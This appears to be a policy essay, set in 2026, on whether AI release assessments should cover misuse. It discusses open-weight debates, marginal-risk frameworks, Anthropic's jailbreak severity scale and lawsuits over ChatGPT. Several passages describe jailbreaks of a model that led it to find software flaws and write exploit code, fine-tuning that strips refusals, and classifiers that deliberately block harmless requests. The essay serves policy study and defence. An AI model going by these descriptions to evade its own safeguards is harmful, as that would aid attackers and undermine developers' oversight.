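In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but CBS News reports that the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models. This is only one case, but it shows that safeguards against hacking can hinder a victim's investigation.

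Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, thinks this kind of drawback makes restrictions counterproductive. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams watch for them, when they can take an open-weight model only a few months behind and remove its safety training. Restrictions on closed models would then mostly affect defenders, who outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. He supports this partly by noting that attackers haven't transformed their operations with AI, although it has been good at deceiving people for a few years. That record is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about models that can find and exploit flaws by themselves.

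These arguments are about safeguards, though, and an assessment can cover misuse without recommending a stricter filter. The developer of Model V might learn from such an assessment that its classifier blocks many security teams and few intruders, and loosen it as a result. Saxe himself wants closed models to come with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response, which all require the developer to know what misuse looks like.

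### The position in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their conclusion but changed their argument for it. In 2024 they relied mainly on the model's lack of context, and in 2025 they added that trained refusals were inherently weak and unlikely to be fixable. By 2026 their argument depended on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society can withstand attacks. They point to automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed people for years and which anyone can download for free. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, so the tools became a core part of defence.

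They now also concede that early computer worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk from AI. They accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that evaluations before deployment, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They put the gap between the most advanced capabilities and publicly available ones at a few months at most. If defenders have so little time, they need to know as early as possible how a new model could help an attacker, which is a good reason to assess misuse before release.

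Developers of open-weight models have publicly defended themselves in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July whose signatories include Meta, Mistral and Nvidia. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend despite offering mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), while Anthropic did not sign. The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but oppose prohibiting release. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

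The signatories don't claim that developers should ignore misuse, and they praise openness for allowing more red teaming. But they don't ask for developers to be required to do it before release, and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Nobody can recall released weights, so a demonstrated harm comes too late to affect the decision to release them. The signatories also have money at stake. *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that Nvidia benefits when many small builders need chips, and that the chip controls and mandatory testing Anthropic prefers would favour companies that already own a lot of computing power.

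Three days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). He supports mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) calls his position ambiguous because he defends open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year.

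The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher about those who oppose any restriction, saying in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that no law can both let anyone publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks. A defender could answer that a ban wouldn't deal with those risks either, because dangerous weights would circulate anyway. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* disputes this, arguing that US law can reach the hosting sites and rented servers that most people use to get or run weights. It concedes that the law cannot easily reach companies and customers abroad.

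Buytaert accepts that release may be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control over a model. He would let a government block a release given clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but he thought one eventually would. To know when one does, someone will have to test what the model can do for a person who means harm.

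## The case for covering misuse only above a threshold of added risk

Buytaert would compare a model with existing tools before letting a government block its release. The intermediate position on misuse applies the same comparison to release decisions in general. A developer should assess misuse, including jailbreaks and fine-tuning, but a bad result should count against the release only if the release would enable serious harm beyond what people can already do with other models, ordinary software or a search engine. Withholding a model doesn't protect anyone from an attack that a free download already makes possible, and it deprives legitimate users of the model.

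### Six steps from a threat to an estimate

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a framework for estimating marginal risk. Narayanan was one of the co-authors. They wrote it for open-weight models, though most of it also works for models behind an interface. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists its six steps. For an open release of Model V, the flaw-finding model from the earlier example, they might go like this:

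1. Specify the threat. "Criminals use Model V to break into small hospitals and demand a ransom" is specific enough to analyse, while "cyber misuse" is not.
2. Describe the risk without the open model. Criminals already extort hospitals using stolen passwords and tools they buy from each other.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as backups, software updates and police work.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk. One could ask two equally skilled groups of hackers to attack copies of a hospital's systems, one group with Model V and the other with the best tools already available, and compare how many get in.
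5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. If hospitals can run Model V on their own systems and fix what it finds, the added risk may soon shrink. If they have nobody to install the fixes, it won't.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that the hackers in the trial are as good as real criminals.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. For example, researchers can show that a model accurately answers questions about a pathogen but not check whether a search engine does so equally well. Some of the researchers' disagreements arose because they had worked on different steps of the risk analysis and made different assumptions.

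This finding is from early 2024 and is weak evidence about the models of 2026. It shows that nobody had measured the marginal risk properly, not that the risk was low. Whether missing evidence blocks a release depends on who has the burden of proof. In a safety case the developer has it, and couldn't release the model without good evidence about its marginal risk. Under a rule that allows a release unless somebody shows that it adds serious harm, the developer could release the model despite the same lack of evidence. The six steps are compatible with both rules. They also don't specify how much added risk is too much, so anyone who holds the intermediate position has to set the threshold separately.

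### Harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic used a similar comparison to judge a single jailbreak. Amazon researchers had prompted Claude Fable 5, a public model with strong safeguards against hacking, to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The incident led to US export controls and the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had not exposed any abilities unique to Fable 5.

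Fable 5's classifiers blocked such ordinary work because of what Anthropic calls a safety margin. A classifier sometimes misclassifies a harmful request as harmless, so Anthropic sets it to block many requests that are probably harmless too. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate users.

Anthropic uses the margin to distinguish three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak unblocks requests inside the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, but none of the clearly harmful behaviour the classifiers mainly target. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one harmful behaviour, and Anthropic usually considers it low to moderate in severity because the attacker can't do much else with it. The third kind, universal jailbreaks, worries the company most. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 and considered all the reported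 jailbreaks minor.

Safety margins are a good argument for setting a threshold. If a developer blocks many harmless requests as a margin, people have more refusals to get past, so they will probably report more jailbreaks of its model than of a model with no margin. A rule that counted every jailbreak against a release would therefore penalise developers for being cautious.

But keeping the margin means blocking some harmless requests, and its size changes. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later update in the opposite direction, after which the biology classifier blocks many fewer harmless requests. With a thinner margin, a technique that used to unblock only harmless requests might also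 unblock harmful ones.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which has four criteria. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's strongest models for defensive work.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | What earns a low score or zero |
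|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works for many targets, tasks or kinds of attack | The technique works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | The jailbreak works on the first or second try and takes little skill | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries |
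| Discoverability | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret |

The first two criteria describe what the attacker gets, and the other two describe how soon this could become a real problem. Capability gain is about hacking expertise, while ease of weaponization is about skill with language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker still needs expertise if only some of the exploits work and it takes an expert to tell which.

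A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, or "informational", however easy it is to find and use. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level of CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor may raise the provisional level, for example if the jailbreak will take a long time to fix or becomes much worse when combined with other known jailbreaks, but may not lower it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. An SQL injection (a common way to attack a website's database) of the kind found in ordinary tutorials is CJS-0.

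Anthropic's longest example is about Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. Anthropic imagines that someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw. Two versions are set in December 2021 and no other tool can find the flaw, so the jailbreak counts as severe. In the third version, set in the present day, every scanner detects the flaw, and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0. The model does the same thing each time, and the level changes only because the other available tools have improved.

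0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, uses a different kind of scale. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases the score on how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects, how many subjects it works for and how dangerous the output is. For anthrax, 0DIN checks whether the answer covers steps such as growing and processing the bacterium. A jailbreak could presumably score well on this test with material already available in a library, a kind of result that supporters of the intermediate position want to discount.

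Adding up scores can also produce odd rankings. A public, easy and broad technique with a modest capability gain might outscore a secret, laborious jailbreak that helps experts enormously against one target, because the second earns few points for anything except capability gain. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* warns that limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting an assessor raise the level if even a narrow or unreliable technique reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software. But some of the most dangerous cases then depend on the assessor's judgement rather than the calculation.

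### Reception and a second scale

Anthropic was the first to use the scale. The Spanish security blog El lado del mal says in *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) that the company created it to measure the jailbreaks that researchers report to its new bounty programme. The blog considers this a big change, because the equivalent programme for ChatGPT still excluded jailbreaks. The newsletter Resilient Cyber also welcomed the proposal in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, whose title refers to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. It thinks AI companies have now recognised a need that those teams recognised years ago.

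In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls Anthropic's earlier document "strikingly similar", but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the new one. Like Anthropic's document, the Forum's framework uses four criteria and compares a jailbreak with existing tools. It scores each criterion from zero to three, and capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should make an easy but nearly useless jailbreak less likely to get a high rating. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

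The idea has spread within the industry, but mainly as a way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. To use either scale as a test for release, a developer would need a further rule, such as "do not release a model with a known jailbreak above CJS-2".

### When every release raises the baseline

Suppose a regulator blocks any release that would increase successful break-ins by more than 20 per cent. Five developers then release models one after another, and each model increases break-ins by 15 per cent over the level just before its release. All five models pass, and the number of break-ins doubles. The same thing can happen with a single developer that compares each new model with its last one.

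Under Anthropic's rules for Fable 5, classifiers are supposed to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Flaws that other models can already find are in a lower-risk category, where Anthropic expects to allow many requests. As other models improve, more flaws will move into this category, even if nobody decides that helping people find them has become safer.

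Under such a threshold, the least careful developer can also set the standard for everyone else. The Forum's framework counts models with fewer safeguards among the alternatives an attacker already has. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported the results of running the same attacks on four frontier models. The attacks produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two least secure models and none for the two most secure. If the less secure models are about as capable, the developers of the more secure ones could loosen their safeguards and argue that this adds almost no risk, because attackers can already use the others.

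A defender of the intermediate position can reply that the comparison is accurate. The first four models would remain available even if the fifth developer withheld its own, so that developer should answer only for the 15 per cent it would add. This reply defends the fifth developer well, but it is a poor argument for a regulator, who makes the rule for all five and can take the total into account.

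Another reply is that the baseline often rises because defenders have caught up. Finding Log4Shell no longer helps an attacker much, since scanners detect the flaw everywhere. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that an advanced capability may later become commonplace defensive practice. But the baseline also rises when attackers get a better tool and defenders have not yet responded. A single score for capability gain combines these two cases, whereas Kapoor and colleagues separate them by assessing existing risks and existing defences in different steps.

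One remedy is to also compare each model with the tools available on a fixed date, so that small increases in risk add up. But this could eventually block a model that adds no risk beyond that of tools already available. A regulator might therefore use the fixed-date comparison to decide when the whole industry needs stricter safeguards, and a comparison with current tools to judge individual releases.

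The added risk also depends on what the model is compared with. An earlier policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* summarises, allows comparison with either closed models or pre-existing technologies, while OpenAI compared its open-weight gpt-oss models with other open models. Releasing the weights of Model V may add risk even if its developer already sells it through an interface, because attackers who used the interface had to get past a classifier and risked losing their accounts. At least five of the models in Anthropic's comparison for Fable 5 were its own, and a company can still restrict its own older models. Kimi K2.7 is better evidence, because anyone can download it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called this "baselining challenge" an open question and suggested that companies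 might benefit from common practices.

### Companies that score themselves

Because a score of zero for capability gain settles the matter, whoever chooses the tools for comparison strongly influences the result. In June 2026 Anthropic chose them while its own product was suspended. Its conclusion may well have been right. *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, a Techzine article otherwise suspicious of the company's motives, agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, though Techzine admitted it knew little about the details.

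When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, a company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company said that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon, and that the researcher had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused. This distinction is sensible if separate classifiers provide most of the protection, but the company decided both what counts as a jailbreak and whether one had occurred.

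*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, objects that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It proposes that government agencies define hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and that independent examiners work inside the companies. Hazard levels might also help with the rising baseline, because a model's level would not depend on what other models can already do, just as a laboratory that handles a dangerous virus needs strict precautions even if ten other laboratories have it.

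Anthropic's defenders can point to several checks. Assessors can't lower a level once they have calculated it, and outside researchers can submit jailbreaks for review. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, and it has promised the government early access to some future models. But the rule against lowering a level applies only after somebody has scored the four criteria. Having an outsider choose the comparison tools and score the capability gain would be a more useful check.

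### Scores that go out of date

A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero for discoverability. Posting it online raises that to the full score, even though the model hasn't changed. Breadth can also increase when people find that a technique for one kind of flaw works for others, and a jailbreak becomes easier to weaponize once someone builds it into a tool.

The consequences of misuse also depend on what customers connect the model to after release. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its customer records, and someone uses a jailbreak to make the agent reveal them. The attacker may have gained no new hacking ability, so a comparison with existing tools could understate the harm. Kumari, in *Explained* (2026), reports Microsoft's view that one should judge such incidents by their consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone.

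A developer can only score the jailbreaks it knows about. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and expects people to find more of them. Low scores for known jailbreaks are therefore weak evidence about what users will be able to do in the following year.

For a model on the developer's own servers, the natural response is to keep scoring jailbreaks and fixing them. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. This approach is reasonable when a fix is likely to arrive before anyone does serious damage. It doesn't help with released weights, where a careful assessor would assume that people will eventually find and share a broad, easy way around the safeguards. Capability gain is then the only criterion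 worth scoring, and the assessor has to measure it by comparing the model without safeguards to the tools attackers already have.

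## How foreseeability is judged

Those who want assessments to cover misuse limit the duty to what the developer can reasonably foresee. The scope of that duty depends on how broadly "reasonably foreseeable" is read. Counting every imaginable misuse would make the duty endless, while counting only ordinary carelessness would leave out most of the misuse that people worry about. Lawmakers took the phrase from product safety, where engineers apply it to products such as power presses and infusion pumps. Courts use a related test to decide who pays for an injury.

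### From careless operators to attackers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish Guide 51 for committees that write safety standards. The guide defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", including that of children and elderly people. ISO 12100, the general standard for designing safe machinery, applies this definition to machines. Its examples include operators who lose concentration, react by reflex when something goes wrong, take the easiest way to finish a job, or feel pressure to keep the machine running.

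Some operators disable safety measures on purpose, though they don't want to hurt anyone. Under ISO 12100, designers therefore consider why operators might do this, for instance because a guard slows production or is awkward to use. A worker who tapes down the switch that stops a press when its guard is open is much like a programmer who jailbreaks Model V, the flaw-finding model, because it keeps refusing to examine her own code. In both cases, the designer can predict that people will bypass the safeguard because it gets in their way. So even the machinery version of the test covers a good deal of jailbreaking, although its examples involve impatience rather than malice.

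A note in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, states that foreseeable misuse can be intentional. Intentional misuse isn't necessarily malicious, as when a nurse silences an alarm so that a patient can sleep. IEC 62366-1, a companion standard on usability, classifies sabotage and reckless use separately as abnormal use. This category covers deliberate acts that a manufacturer can't reasonably prevent by designing the controls better, though the manufacturer may still have to protect against them in other ways.

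ISO 21448 deals with cars whose automated functions work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. It covers drivers who trust the system too much and stop watching the road. It excludes cybersecurity threats and also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which it calls feature abuse. Carmakers address hacking under another standard, ISO/SAE 21434. By analogy, security engineers would handle a malicious jailbreak of Model V. This division makes sense for a carmaker that writes both kinds of document, but it doesn't justify leaving attacks out when an AI developer publishes only one assessment.

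The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires a machine's control system, where the risks call for it, to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that would create a hazard. EU lawmakers therefore accept that malice can be foreseeable. But the rule covers attacks on the machine, such as a hacker making a factory robot swing at the workers around it. It doesn't make the manufacturer of a nail gun responsible for an owner who shoots someone with it. A criminal who jailbreaks Model V to extort money from a hospital attacks the product's safeguards and then uses the product against someone else. The regulation is therefore a good precedent for testing whether the safeguards hold, but a much weaker one for holding the developer responsible for the extortion.

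### The wording of Article 3(13)

Most participants in the AI debate now use the definition in Article 3(13) of the *EU AI Act* (2024). It closely resembles the older definition, so the differences are easy to see.

| Part of the definition | Guide 51 and ISO 12100 | Article 3(13) | Practical difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the use departs from | What the supplier or designer intended | "not in accordance with its intended purpose" | The provider's own documents and advertising fix the purpose |
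| How predictable the behaviour is | "Readily predictable" | "reasonably foreseeable" | Probably includes behaviour that takes some thought to predict |
| Whose behaviour counts | Human behaviour, with a note in Guide 51 about all types of users | "human behaviour" | Neither text requires the person to be well-meaning |
| Other causes | None | "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems" | Covers trouble that arises between pieces of software |

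The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials. If the developer of Model V advertises it as able to audit any software, the developer can hardly call an audit of somebody else's software unintended. A narrower description would turn more uses into misuses, but the definition would still cover the foreseeable ones, so narrowing the purpose is a less effective way to make an assessment easier.

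"Reasonably foreseeable" may be a little broader than "readily predictable", because a careful person would anticipate some behaviour that isn't obvious. But the wording doesn't support a firm conclusion, because the definition explains foreseeable misuse by referring to foreseeable behaviour, which is close to circular, and doesn't say how likely the behaviour has to be.

The words about other systems are new and matter more, since they cover kinds of misuse that have no real equivalent for a press operator in a factory. An attacker can have a program send Model V thousands of variations on a prompt until one works. An AI agent can also pass Model V a series of harmless-looking tasks without revealing their combined purpose.

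Fine-tuning fits the definition in Article 3(13) less well, because the definition is about use, and a person who fine-tunes a model changes it first. The EU AI Act has a separate term, "substantial modification", for certain changes that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment. One could argue that fine-tuning belongs only under that term, or that running an altered copy of a system is still a predictable use of that system. The definition doesn't settle this, and it refers to AI systems, whereas the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

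### What a careful provider ought to predict

*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) examines how much foresight the Act demands. Teichmann judges foreseeability by what a reasonable provider would predict, given current knowledge of how people behave and where the system will run. A provider therefore has to study its users and can't plead ignorance if it didn't. His examples include a busy doctor who relies too heavily on a diagnostic tool, and a hacker who feeds false data to a system that balances an electricity grid. He counts malicious actors as foreseeable without arguing the point, and his malicious examples are all attacks on the system itself.

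Teichmann links foreseeability to the state of the art, which is roughly what competent developers can currently do to reduce a risk, and to the residual risk, which is what remains once they have done it. He interprets the Act through a principle from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a provider keeps reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. These standards tighten over time, so if other developers find a good defence against a type of attack, a provider that ignores it can no longer call the remaining risk acceptable.

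A misuse can be foreseeable without the provider having to eliminate it. Teichmann reads one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles) as saying that providers need not retrain a system against every foreseeable misuse. They should still document such misuse and warn about it. This answers a common objection that reading foreseeability broadly would demand the impossible.

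He is less clear about risks that nobody knows how to remove. He writes that a provider should not deploy a high-risk system if the best available measures still leave an unacceptable risk. Later, in the electricity example, he suggests that a provider could argue that a risk nobody can solve is acceptable until somebody does. The two statements lead to very different results for jailbreaks, because no developer can yet prevent them completely. The later statement, taken alone, would excuse any developer that did as well as its competitors, however many people a successful attack might kill. The earlier one is more plausible for severe harms, and it means that a developer must consider how bad the harm would be before treating an unsolved risk as acceptable.

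### How courts treat misuse and crime

American product liability law covers misuse in more detail than the standards do. A product can be defective even if the injured person misused it, as long as the maker could have foreseen the misuse. Under California's standard jury instruction, a maker who blames misuse for the whole injury must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it wasn't reasonably foreseeable, and that it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Less extraordinary misuse may still reduce what the maker has to pay.

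The maker is liable only if its conduct legally caused the harm, and a crime by someone else can break that causal link, in which case lawyers call the crime a superseding cause. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, makes an exception if the defendant should have realised that it was creating an opportunity for such a crime. The defendant can also be liable if the danger of that crime is what made its conduct negligent. For example, a hotel that doesn't repair the locks on its rooms can still be liable when a burglar does the damage.

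Makers of general-purpose goods have done better in court than hotels. After terrorists attacked the World Trade Center in 1993 with a fertiliser bomb, the building's owner sued fertiliser manufacturers, arguing that they should have made their product harder to turn into an explosive. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court rejected the claim and held that the manufacturers could not reasonably have foreseen the attack. The court ruled this way even though other people had built fertiliser bombs before, so past incidents don't always persuade a court that misuse was foreseeable.

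The developer of an open-weight model can plausibly compare itself to the fertiliser maker. A company that hosts its model keeps some control over it, so it is somewhat closer to the hotel. Neither comparison determines what an assessment should cover, because a court decides who should pay for one past injury, while an assessor considers what could happen across all of a model's users. A developer could therefore have an excellent defence in court against a harm it should have considered before release.

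### OpenAI's misuse defence

OpenAI has raised foreseeability in *Raine v. OpenAI*. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company over ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot, which he first used for schoolwork, later gave him detailed instructions for killing himself. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI answered in November that the harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". It also noted that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm.

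These labels mean different things. Raine's use may have been unauthorised because the terms forbade it, and unintended because OpenAI built ChatGPT for other things, but neither makes it unforeseeable. If anything, the ban suggests OpenAI expected some users to ask about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, denies there was any misuse and says Raine used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

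OpenAI's argument about causation doesn't depend on whether Raine's use of ChatGPT was foreseeable. Thubron reports OpenAI's claims that Raine had told ChatGPT he began having suicidal thoughts at age 11, and that he had sought help from people around him, who ignored him. A court could find his use of ChatGPT foreseeable and still disagree with his parents about what caused his death.

No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence by late November 2026. In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) put *Raine* and eleven other lawsuits into one proceeding, which Raine's parents had opposed, and paused them until a trial judge took over. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

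*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more private suits in October and expect them to join the proceeding. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in the same week, and some of them note in their complaints that its guardrails are easy to circumvent. If the states can prove that OpenAI knew this, the company will find it harder to call the circumvention unforeseeable.

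In one of the coordinated cases, the estate of Suzanne Adams is suing over her murder by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who then killed himself. ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions about her. Adams was not the user, so the court may have to decide whether a user's crime breaks the chain of causation. Soelberg's own estate has sued in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April a judge allowed that suit to continue alongside the state case but did not decide whether OpenAI was liable for either death.

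In an older case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had used a role-playing chatbot heavily, died by suicide. The case ended without a verdict when the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 (Homeland Security News Wire, *How Should AI Be Regulated?*). Lawyers still discuss a 2025 court opinion in the case, partly because it bears on whether a chatbot's output is a product or a form of expression. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) discusses this question. Product liability law, including its rules on misuse, applies most easily if the output is a product.

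### Foreseeing a crime and foreseeing a criminal

The lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University raise the questions of whether OpenAI could foresee this kind of attack and whether it could foresee this gunman's plans. The gunman had asked ChatGPT for information that allegedly helped him plan the attack. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* quotes Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the two people killed, as saying that "OpenAI knew this would happen", because it had happened before. OpenAI replied in court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, Curley (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

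Both statements could be true, because a company could be confident that some of its users were planning violence without being able to name any of them. In the filings that led to the California proceeding, the plaintiffs cite OpenAI's claim of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If one user in a million tried to plan an act of violence, there would be more than 700 of them. A release assessment needs only the general prediction that some users will try. Whether OpenAI should have recognised this gunman from his conversations is a question about monitoring after release.

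The second question is hard even with hindsight. According to CyberScoop, the complaint argues that his hundreds of chats, taken together, showed a possible plan aimed at his own university. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) counters that most people who contemplate suicide don't become mass shooters, and that someone afraid of a school shooting could easily ask what would happen after one. This objection is convincing for any single question but less convincing for the whole chat history, which is what the complaint relies on. It still shows why an assessor shouldn't assume that monitoring will catch every user with a plan.

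Misuse is much easier to foresee once a developer has singled out a user. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI flagged the account of the alleged gunman in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in 2025 but didn't alert the police. In another case, a woman said her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would do so again. A California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Developers can't predict such individuals in an assessment, but they can include a plan for responding when they find one.

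The Florida court may never decide what misuse was foreseeable, because OpenAI could win on other grounds. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that the company isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The two sides also disagree about free speech, with a widow arguing that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended lawsuits in late November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

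### Five kinds of evidence

The standards and the court cases suggest looking at published attacks, past incidents, the cost and skill an attack requires, the number of people motivated to try it, and the incentives the release creates. They don't provide a checklist for AI.

Published attacks are the easiest evidence of foreseeability to use, because a reasonable developer ought to know about a technique once somebody has described it in public. If only the developer's actual knowledge counted, a company could make a misuse unforeseeable by not testing for it. Whatever the developer's own testers have found should count as well, even if it remains secret.

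Past incidents are strong evidence that a misuse is foreseeable when the circumstances are similar, because they show that people do it and not just that they could. But a lack of incidents means little for a new capability. If Model V is the first model that can break into a certain kind of hospital system, nobody will have used a model to do it before.

Cost, skill and the number of motivated people should be considered together. If N people try a misuse and each independently has a probability p of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one in a thousand, at least one success is practically certain if 10,000 people try, but the probability is only about 2 per cent if 20 people try. A developer will rarely know N or p well, but even rough guesses can show whether a misuse is nearly inevitable or quite unlikely.

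The formula fails when attackers share what they find. If one person finds a jailbreak and posts it, the other 9,999 don't have to find it themselves. So for any attack that people can copy, the developer should consider the skill of the best attacker willing to share, which may be far above the average user's.

ISO 12100 covers people's incentives to defeat the guards on machinery, and the same issue arises with AI safeguards. People try harder to get past a safeguard if the model behind it can do something that nothing else can, or if the safeguard blocks a lot of legitimate work, as Fable 5's cautious classifiers did.

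### A posted jailbreak, cheap fine-tuning and a state

The evidence looks very different for three ways of misusing Model V.

| Evidence | Jailbreak posted online | Cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals | Costly attack by a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published attacks | Yes, by definition | Yes, including in research papers | Few, since states keep their methods secret |
| Past incidents | Common | Common with open weights, where people share altered copies | Little public record involving AI models |
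| Cost and skill | Copying and pasting | Modest for the first person, almost none for those who download the result | Large budget and specialist staff |
| Motivated people | Many, mostly without harmful aims | Many, mostly without harmful aims | A handful of determined governments |
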